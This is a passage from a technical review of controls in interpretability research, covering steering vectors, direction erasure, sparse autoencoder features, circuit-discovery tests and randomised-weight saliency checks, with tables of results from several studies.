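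Results from Llama-3.2-3B show why the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction had a reliably larger effect than erasing a covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions, which many studies would report as specificity. But erasing a label-scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The scrambled direction's edits were a median of 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue direction's, so larger edits don't explain the result.

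With the covariance-matched direction as the control, the effect would have passed only the looser standard of a reliable difference. Only one of this model's 12 comparisons met the stricter limit of one half, so at least two of the three erasures with covariance-matched directions failed it. Those directions removed about 1.9 times as much of the state as the cue direction did, which may have inflated their effects.

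The scrambled direction also carries information about the cue, because it is a mixture of the same differences between twins, and option effects account for about 95 percent of the variation in those differences. However the labels are scrambled, the result must lie mostly within the dimensions that encode the cued option, and the seven options in the data allow at most six of these. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that the effect depends on the particular pair of options, but it can't show that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh describes the control as a stress test rather than a way to isolate the cue's identity, because scrambling changes which options appear together.

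#### The result that passed

Llama-3.2-1B met the full rule when the experimenter exchanged the component along the cue direction, but an audit of the edits weakens this result. Scaling a direction to length one doesn't fix the size of the edit, which also depends on how far the states differ along that direction. The real edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. To first order, enlarging the scrambled edits to match would multiply their effect by about 2.7, from 19 percent of the real effect to about half.

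Even with matched edits, it would be unclear what the model uses, because changing the cue from X to X′ changes both the option it names and whether it agrees with the answer being explained, and this design can't separate the two. Erasing the direction in the same model also appeared to succeed, with a reliably positive effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to finalise the design, but the effect on the test questions was −0.0006, which was indistinguishable from zero.

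The largest effect is only 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the cue. The edits applied to one token at one layer, and later layers could still get information about the cue from its words earlier in the prompt. Whether the explanations use the cue therefore remains unresolved under Eftekharizadeh's rule for failed controls.

### Steering vectors that pass stricter controls

Some directions pass stricter controls. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector was an average difference between paired examples. Raj chose the layer and strength on validation data, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three general tests. Raj then measured the effect on new questions with two possible answers.

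Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Raj compared each setting with 20 control directions of each kind:

| Control | Average gain from control directions | Settings where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile | Lowest share for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | 0.001 | 96% | 91% |
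| Label-scrambled | 0.001 | 72% | 53% |
| KL-matched | 0.003 | 84% | 80% |

The near-zero averages are weak evidence because positive and negative effects cancel. The percentiles are more informative, although with 20 draws the percentile threshold is close to the largest control effect. They suggest that neither size nor general disruption explains the effects of most of the vectors. Label-scrambling was again the strictest control, especially for Llama 3.1. Some vectors probably failed this control because scrambled directions happened to resemble the real vector, so those failures don't show that the vectors lacked specificity.

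These controls covered only the two-answer questions. When the models wrote free text, sycophancy rose and fell with the direction of steering, from 1.35 to 2.77 on a scale of 0 to 4. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. General damage would be expected to have the same effect in both directions, and control vectors in the free-text test would have helped to check that explanation.

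#### Specific in one model and not in another

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) obtained different results from two models. They tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For each prompt, they made a version with mismatched examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat", and tested whether adding the vector would restore the right answer. An effect of 1 equals the gain from replacing the final token's state at the chosen layer and every later one with its state from the correct prompt.

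In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish had an effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length had effects from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense had an effect of 0.54. A random direction had an effect of 0.18, but three other directions taken from real activations had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen vector might have seemed specific.

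Two of those three directions came from differences between correct and mismatched prompts for the same task, so their success doesn't count against specificity. The main evidence that the Qwen vector wasn't specific therefore comes from a single direction, the function vector for another task, which had an effect of at least 0.61.

The size of the push may explain part of the contrast. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between correct and mismatched prompts, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. A large enough push can move the state far outside its usual range, where several directions may favour the same answer. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the natural length, their effects fell to 0.007 and 0.017. The models also differed in task and layer, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference was responsible.

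The size of the edits may also help explain why Raj's vectors did better than Eftekharizadeh's directions. Raj chose the layers where steering worked best and could vary the strength, whereas Eftekharizadeh chose the layers where the cue was easiest to read and made edits limited by what the state already contained. The experiments also support different claims. Adding a vector tests whether it can change an output, which it may do even if the model never uses that direction on its own. Erasing or exchanging a component comes closer to testing what the model does use.

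The controls also depend on whether the intervention adds a direction or erases it. Adding *v* and adding −*v* tend to have opposite effects, so the effects of partial overlap with the real vector average out over many scrambled directions. Erasing a direction has the same effect whichever sign it has, so the effects of overlap don't cancel.

#### What norm-matched controls miss

A steering vector can capture the letter of an answer option instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector towards "expected" should now favour the letter newly assigned to that meaning, but it might still favour C if it had captured the letter.

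Under all five reassignments, the vectors followed the original letters more than the meanings. In one case, the push towards the original letter was 3.07 on a logarithmic scale, and the push towards the intended meaning was −0.97. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random vectors of equal length. This norm-matched control worked as intended, but it didn't address this error. Label-scrambling wouldn't reveal the error either, because it breaks the link with both the letters and the meanings. The pattern varied between tasks, and in a test of moral judgements the vectors followed the meanings more.

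Shih and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which an edit should produce a particular new output. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited 16 dimensions of the activation at the written state so that it represented the opposite bit, without changing the text. If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

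This happened in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for edits to random subspaces of the same dimension. A disturbance that made the model guess would give about 50 percent. When the experimenters changed the next move, the prediction changed with it, which general fragility can't easily explain. The model had learned to write out the state being edited, so the result may not apply to states that form without such training.

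### Why erasing one direction does not test necessity

A direction can fail these tests even if the model needs the information it represents. Researchers often find a direction with a probe, erase it, and take a small loss of performance to mean that the model doesn't need the information. This inference assumes that the erasure removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested that assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations. In every case, the new probe was about as accurate as the original. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for one small transformer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a Mamba network.

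The size of the performance loss after erasing a probe's direction does not establish whether the information was necessary. Suppose the state contains the same answer *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Erasing its direction leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. If later layers use the first number, performance collapses even though *y* is still in the state. If they use the second, performance stays the same even though the model needs *y*.

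A more thorough method repeats the process, with the experimenter fitting a probe, removing its direction and fitting another to what remains, until linear probes do no better than chance or the process reaches a fixed limit. Jiang erased all the collected directions from the running network and compared the result with erasing the same number of random ones. The tasks included parity (whether a binary string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far) and the depth of nested brackets. In the table, 0 means no loss of accuracy and 1 means a fall to chance.

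| Model and task | Directions erased | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | About 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 100 of 128 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 256 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

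Erasing one direction had reduced the small networks' performance on parity and a permutation task by at most 4.9 percent, which would have suggested that they hardly needed the information. Erasing the larger subspaces reduced performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. In the tenth, the average reduction was 0.46, and one Mamba network lost no performance even though erasing 23 directions was enough to bring the probe close to chance. That network could still solve the task without linearly readable parity at that layer.

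The random subspaces are a lenient control for parity. Erasing 96 random directions out of 128 leaves about a quarter of the squared length of any direction the network needs, which may be enough for a choice between two answers at the last layer. Jiang also tested single random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and none lowered relative accuracy by more than 0.004. Matching whole random subspaces in the same way would strengthen the comparison.

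The erasure was often incomplete. In the two larger models, it reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before reaching its limit on the number of directions removed. Even a complete erasure by this method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the information may survive in another form.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's features after the text that activates them most. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether such a name predicts what happens when the feature is removed. The experimenters trained autoencoders at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labeled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. They call this ratio enrichment.

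The experimenters tried the same procedure on four nulls at each layer: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates shuffled, a real feature with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. Enrichment rejected all 16. This was an easy test, because the nulls scored at most 1.2, while the features used to make the noisy versions scored 137 to 187.

They then removed each of the 150 most enriched features per layer on separate text. Let Δ*L*_C be the increase in prediction loss where the associated token comes next, and Δ*L*_other the increase elsewhere. They computed

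*S* = (Δ*L*_C − Δ*L*_other) / standard error of the difference,

and counted the label as supported if *S* exceeded 1.96 and Δ*L*_C was positive. Every feature had up to three matched controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different associated token. The experimenters tested the effect of removing these controls on the original feature's token.

Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment therefore provides information about a feature's effect beyond how often and how strongly the feature is active. But more than half of the enriched features did not pass, even though enrichment had rejected every null. A test that rejects every null can exclude those particular cases, but some of the features it accepts may still lack the claimed effect.

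#### When the positive control fails

A feature might fail the ablation test because its label is wrong or because the test is too insensitive. To distinguish these cases, the experimenters also removed the direction in which the associated token's logit rises fastest. Removing it should harm predictions of that token more than predictions of other tokens.

| Layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
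|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the positive control almost always had the opposite of its intended effect, and at layer 16 it also exceeded the 10 percent limit for wrong signs. This could happen if the state pointed away from the token along the chosen direction, so that erasing that component made the token more likely. The test may still have detected real effects, since it supported 42 percent of the enriched features at layer 8. But without a working positive control, there is no way to tell how many real effects it missed in the larger model.

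The most reliable result therefore comes from Pythia-160M alone, where the test supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. It also detected 90% of the positive controls, so low sensitivity seems unlikely to explain most of the cases where it found no support. However, the positive controls follow the direction with the strongest first-order effect on the token, and the test may be less sensitive to the weaker effects of ordinary features.

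A feature may also have an effect that removal doesn't reveal. When the experimenters activated features where they were normally inactive, 0.65 of the 405 showed the predicted effect. The proportion that did so in at least one of the two tests, ablation or activation, was 0.70, although the activation test had no matched controls. The experimenters had changed several parts of the ablation test, including how they defined a feature's token and matched controls, after seeing an initial result of 0.46 against 0.07. The initial and revised results for enriched features were close, which suggests that these changes didn't create the main finding.

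Sets of features can also pass a norm-matched control without establishing the intended explanation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* removed the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning. This substantially lowered the probability of the answer, whereas removing other active features had almost no effect, even when the removed vectors had similar lengths. But removing an equal number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect. The shared features clearly mattered more than the controls, but their strong activation may explain this just as well as their role in the reasoning.

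## Comparing a circuit with random circuits and with other tasks' circuits

Many interpretability claims are about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. A circuit may include dozens of attention heads or thousands of connections, and removing that many parts usually harms a network whichever parts they are. The damage alone is therefore weak evidence about the circuit. Researchers have compared circuits with random sets of parts and with the circuits of other tasks, and the same circuit often passes one comparison and fails the other.

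### How researchers find and score a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers describe the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge links two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the full graph and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model's output stays below a threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every part and keep the parts with the highest scores.

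Researchers then score the circuit on three properties:

- **Sufficiency.** They let only the circuit's edges carry their normal values, corrupt all the others, and measure how well the model still does the task.
- **Necessity.** They corrupt the circuit and leave the rest intact. The lower the accuracy, the more the model needs the circuit.
- **Minimality.** A circuit should contain nothing it could do without. A simple measure is its share of all edges.

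Small differences in these procedures can greatly change a circuit's apparent accuracy. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

Necessity is hard to interpret because removing *k* components adds *k* vectors to the residual stream. If each vector has length *r* and they point in unrelated directions, their sum has length about *r*√*k*. If they all point the same way, the sum has length *kr*. Removing 25 components therefore changes the stream about 5 times as much as removing one in the first case, and 25 times as much in the second, before any further effects in later layers.

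A large set of components is also likely to include one that every task needs. If five of a model's 200 components are essential for producing any sensible text, a random set of 20 will include at least one of them 41 percent of the time. Removing many components can also remove the backups that would compensate for the loss of a single component through self-repair.

### Three tests for an ideal circuit

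Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three properties into formal statistical tests.

The **equivalence** test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each example. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other about equally often:

| P(circuit scores higher) − ½ | < *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.1, the circuit should win between 40 and 60 percent of the time. The test counts wins, not their size, so a circuit that is only slightly worse on every example fails, while one that makes large errors in both directions can pass.

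In the **independence** test, the experimenter removes the circuit and tests the null hypothesis that the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. If the remaining model still tends to do better on the examples where the full model does better, it retains some information relevant to the task.

The **minimality** test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge *e* in circuit *C*, it measures the average change in score when the experimenter removes that edge:

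*δ*(*e*, *C*) = average of | score of *C* − score of *C* without *e* |.

Shi and colleagues judged whether a value of *δ* is large by comparing it with the values for useless edges. Nobody knows in advance which of a circuit's edges are useless, so they added a random path to the circuit and assumed that it contributed nothing. They then removed one of the added edges and recorded the change. Repeating this with thousands of "inflated" circuits gave a reference distribution. The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has a larger effect than removing an added edge in more than 90 percent of cases. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after correction for the number of edges tested, the circuit isn't minimal.

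In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject that hypothesis. A defective circuit could also pass because there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

They tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so they served as positive controls. Among the other four, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

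| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The greater-than and indirect-object circuits failed the minimality test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the first circuit's edges and a fifth of the second's with little effect on how closely each matched the full model. A circuit could also pass the test while containing edges it barely needed. In the docstring model, removing an added edge had almost no effect, so even a nearly useless edge could exceed the reference distribution. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few edges from that circuit without harm.

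Circuits that fail these strict tests may still be much better than chance. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the four discovered circuits with 100 random ones built from complete paths from input to output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's edges.

The necessity result depended on where the random edges came from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, removing the docstring circuit no longer did more damage than removing random edges.

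Shi and colleagues also found that removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. Replacing everything gives the model's normal output for the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which may explain the extra damage. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

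### When another task's circuit does as much damage

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies both kinds of control to five language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and difficult science questions. For each task and model, the experimenters proceeded as follows:

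1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts and keep the top 10 percent for each prompt.
2. Define the task's circuit *S* as the components that appear in at least half of these selections.
3. Set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. Do the same with a random set *R* from outside the circuit, matched in the number of attention heads and MLP blocks.

They then calculated

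necessity(*S*) = [accuracy without *R* − accuracy without *S*] / accuracy of the intact model.

Two methods scored the components. EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching, averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted prompts. RelP (relevance patching) uses a single gradient calculated by modified rules. The average necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for RelP. Judged by necessity, the circuits mattered for every task except logic.

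The other control replaces the random set with circuits found for other tasks. If Δ_A(*S*_B) is the loss of accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap is

gap(A) = Δ_A(*S*_A) − average of Δ_A(*S*_B) over the other five tasks.

The experimenters repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons. In the table, "reuse" is the share of a single prompt's selection that belongs to the task's circuit, so it measures consistency between prompts.

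| Unit and method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's component-level circuit did almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. Using averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points for the two methods.

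This doesn't contradict the comparison with random sets, because the two controls answer different questions. A random set estimates how fragile the model is to losing that many parts of those types. Other tasks' circuits show whether the damage depends on having found the circuit for this particular task. In the following example, two circuits do equally well against the random set:

| | Circuit of general-purpose parts | Circuit of task-specific parts |
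|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100% | 100% |
| Without a random set | 90% | 90% |
| Without the task's own circuit | 40% | 40% |
| Without another task's circuit | 41% | 88% |
| Necessity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 1 point | 48 points |

The component-level circuits resemble the first column because they share many components. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

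A gap near zero could also arise because one removal already leaves the model guessing, so no other removal can lower its accuracy much further. The experimenters therefore also removed smaller sets, using only components selected for every prompt, and separated the components shared by each pair of circuits from those found in only one. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing components exclusive to a task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. For addition, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent of its accuracy on the other tasks. The method can therefore detect specificity where it exists, and the limit on how far accuracy can fall is unlikely to account for all the small gaps.

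General-purpose components can still be important, for example if many tasks rely on the same retrieval step. But the result is a reason not to call the set "the addition circuit" or to expect that editing it will change only one ability. It also means that overlap between two tasks' circuits is weaker evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm, since circuits for unrelated tasks overlap too.

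Neuron-level circuits pass the specificity test, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, they describe a task poorly, because few neurons recur across prompts. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, gave much the same results as neurons.

The contrast between components and neurons may partly reflect circuit size. The reuse figures imply that a typical EAP-IG circuit includes at least 9 percent of a model's components but less than 1 percent of its neurons. Removing a smaller part of the model leaves more of what tasks share intact, so neuron circuits could look more task-specific even if neurons were no better than components as units of explanation. Comparing circuits whose removal does equal damage to their own tasks would help separate the effect of size from that of the unit chosen.

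### How much a circuit proves by beating random edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They compared each circuit with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100.

This null is very easy to beat because the random edges came from anywhere in the graph and did not have to connect, while copying requires unbroken chains from input to output. Suppose the model needs one particular chain of three edges. In the smallest model, circuits contained about 31 percent of all edges, and a random set of that size would include the chain about 3 percent of the time. In the largest model, circuits contained 2.8 percent of edges, and a random set would include the chain about once in 45,000 draws.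 Real models may have many usable chains, but most sparse random sets probably can't do the task at all. Shi and colleagues' random circuits are harder to beat because they consist of complete paths.

Edges that are individually important can also fail as a set. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to select as many edges as ACDC had kept. In the four larger models, these sets recovered 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 percent for ACDC's circuits. A circuit that outperforms disconnected edges therefore works as a network, but it may not be the only circuit that works, or be specific to its inputs.

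Their own study gives reasons to doubt both. They extracted circuits from prompts made of rarer or more common words, three times for each condition. Two circuits from the same condition had an average overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model but 0.38 in the largest. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one condition, but this is weak evidence that the model handles rare words with separate components. When the experimenters added these edges to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the edges' own condition.

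Adding the condition-specific edges raised accuracy by roughly 12 to 76 points, depending on the model, whereas adding an equal number of random edges raised it by only about 1 to 3 points. The supposedly specialised edges therefore beat the random control but failed the comparison across conditions. As a positive control, the experimenters trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the same analysis detected the difference.

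### How size and single draws distort the comparison

Random removals can also do more damage than chosen ones, as happened with the layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but that result depends heavily on a single draw. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* reports that removing the model's six attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 across five draws. One draw included the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the result for the attention layers. Averaging the logarithms of perplexity would reduce the influence of the extreme draw and give a typical value of at most about 1,250. That is twice the figure for the attention layers, whereas the ordinary average is 66 times that figure.

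Removing the other 18 layers, which use a form of attention that needs less computation, gave a perplexity of 268,337, compared with an average of 1,748,920 for 18 random layers. The first layer can't explain this difference, because it is one of the 18 chosen layers. But the difference matters little, because both removals essentially destroyed the model's ability to predict text. A model that considered every token equally likely would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is at most a few hundred thousand in most language models. On five standard benchmarks, average accuracy was almost identical after random and chosen removals.

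Size can distort the comparison even when every random circuit has a real counterpart of the same size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how often two reasonable analyses would describe the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small differently. Mahale varied the discovery method, the replacement values, the output measure and other settings, and obtained a circuit from each of 7,561 combinations. Mahale then used a fixed rule to describe each circuit by its number of components and by whether most of it lay in early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations lead to different descriptions.

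Over all sizes together, the flip rate was 0.73 for the discovered circuits and 0.68 for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits appeared less consistent than random ones. When Mahale compared only pairs of equal size, the order reversed, with rates of 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones. Results at individual sizes explain why:

| Edges in circuit | Combinations | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
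|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's components, so every such set gets the same description. This lowers the random circuits' overall flip rate, but the agreement comes from their size and the coarse description, not from any stable structure.

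The corrected comparison also has limits. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones at sizes up to 200 edges but less consistent from 500 to 2,000 edges, where the random control could vary little or not at all. Circuits with ten edges make up 53 percent of the equal-size pairs, so they dominate the average. A flip rate measures whether descriptions agree, not whether the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

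### What to match and what to leave free

Some layers are much more fragile than others, so a random set of attention heads makes a fairer control if it comes from the same layers as the chosen heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used this control for four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu selected attention heads by the attention pattern that each task seemed to require, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads from the same layers. These are some of the results for sets of five heads:

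| Model and task | Accuracy lost, chosen heads (points) | Accuracy lost, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, later year | 69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMoE, indirect object | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Pythia 1B, next item in a series | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B, next item in a series | 80.5 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE, next item in a series | 2 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

The control works well for the later-year task, where the chosen heads lie in five different layers and removing random heads from those layers has little effect. In OLMo, all five heads chosen for continuing a series are in the first layer, where removing any five heads is destructive. The comparison suggests the chosen heads matter somewhat more than other heads in that layer. It can't show whether the first layer as a whole does something necessary for the task, because removing any random set damages that layer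 too.

Xu also compared different circuits on the same task. In OLMoE, a set of heads that attend to the previous token had a much larger effect on continuing a series than the heads chosen for that task, with a loss of 58 points compared with 2. The previous-token set contains eight heads instead of five, but the three extra heads seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, removing five heads chosen for recalling which person lives in which city raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. A test that measured only the size of the change would have counted these heads as part of the mechanism.

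Each additional matched property rules out one explanation for the damage, but it may also hide part of the effect under study:

| Property matched | What a larger effect then suggests | What the match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | The damage isn't just due to how many parts are missing | Little, but type, depth and size remain as explanations |
| Type | The damage isn't just due to removing MLP blocks instead of heads | A role that most parts of one type share |
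| Layer | These parts matter more than their neighbours | The importance of the whole layer |
| Norm of the change | The direction of the change matters | Influence that a part has because it writes a large output |
| General importance | The parts matter especially for this task | General-purpose computations that the task needs |

A useful rule from causal inference is to match random circuits on properties that could produce damage even if the claim were false, and to leave unmatched those through which the claimed role has its effect. Depth is worth matching if the claim concerns particular heads, but not if it concerns the layer. Matching on general importance suits a claim about specificity, but it would make a shared retrieval step look irrelevant to every task that uses it. Matching on damage to the task itself guarantees that removing the random set will do equal damage, so it suits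 only studies of what a removal triggers, such as *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

Sometimes too few components remain outside a circuit to form a random set of the same types. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. If reuse there was close to the median, a typical circuit would contain at least 19 of the 26 MLP blocks, leaving at most seven outside it. A random set drawn from outside the circuit could not then match it exactly by type, and removing attention heads instead would probably do too little damage for a fair comparison. Random sets drawn from the whole model could match the circuit's composition, but they would share most of its MLP blocks. In that case, a more informative test would remove smaller groups of MLP blocks from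 inside and outside the circuit.

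## Networks with random weights as a comparison

The controls described so far randomise the perturbation, the direction or the choice of components, but keep the learned weights. A researcher can instead replace those weights with random numbers, run the same method again and compare the results. If both networks give much the same result, the finding doesn't depend on what the network learned.

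Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted ones doesn't test whether the trained network is fragile at a particular place, because training creates fragility as well as useful computations, and random weights remove both. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes is right about 0.1 percent of the time, so no ablation could lower its accuracy by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Block L2B4 in MambaVision-T would therefore look important however many untrained networks it was compared with, even though ablating it did no more damage than shuffled changes did.

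### The saliency checks of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random networks to test saliency methods for image classifiers, mostly methods based on gradients. In the main version, cascading randomisation, they reinitialised the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer downwards, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. They also reinitialised single layers while leaving the others intact.

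Another test shuffles the training labels of small datasets of digit and clothing images, then trains networks until they fit more than 95 percent of the false labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its attribution map for an image matches that of a network trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing how images relate to those labels.

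| Method | How it scores pixels | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Multiply gradients by pixel values or their distance from a baseline | Signs change, outlines remain | Signs change, outlines remain |
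| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and GradCAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM fail. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a bird without a classifier.

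The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar. They stayed similar because the method multiplies by the input. A black background pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever its gradient, and the outline of a digit remains visible however the weights change.

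### Objections and repairs

A method can produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one without ignoring the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in an image of a digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map might highlight it for both networks. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the classifier had to name only the object that belonged to a fixed set of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for the random one. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. They also worry that the check is too weak for choosing between methods, since both methods they tested pass on such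 tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. The structural similarity index, one of the measures in the 2018 study, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. Pure noise therefore passes almost perfectly, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage over smooth ones.

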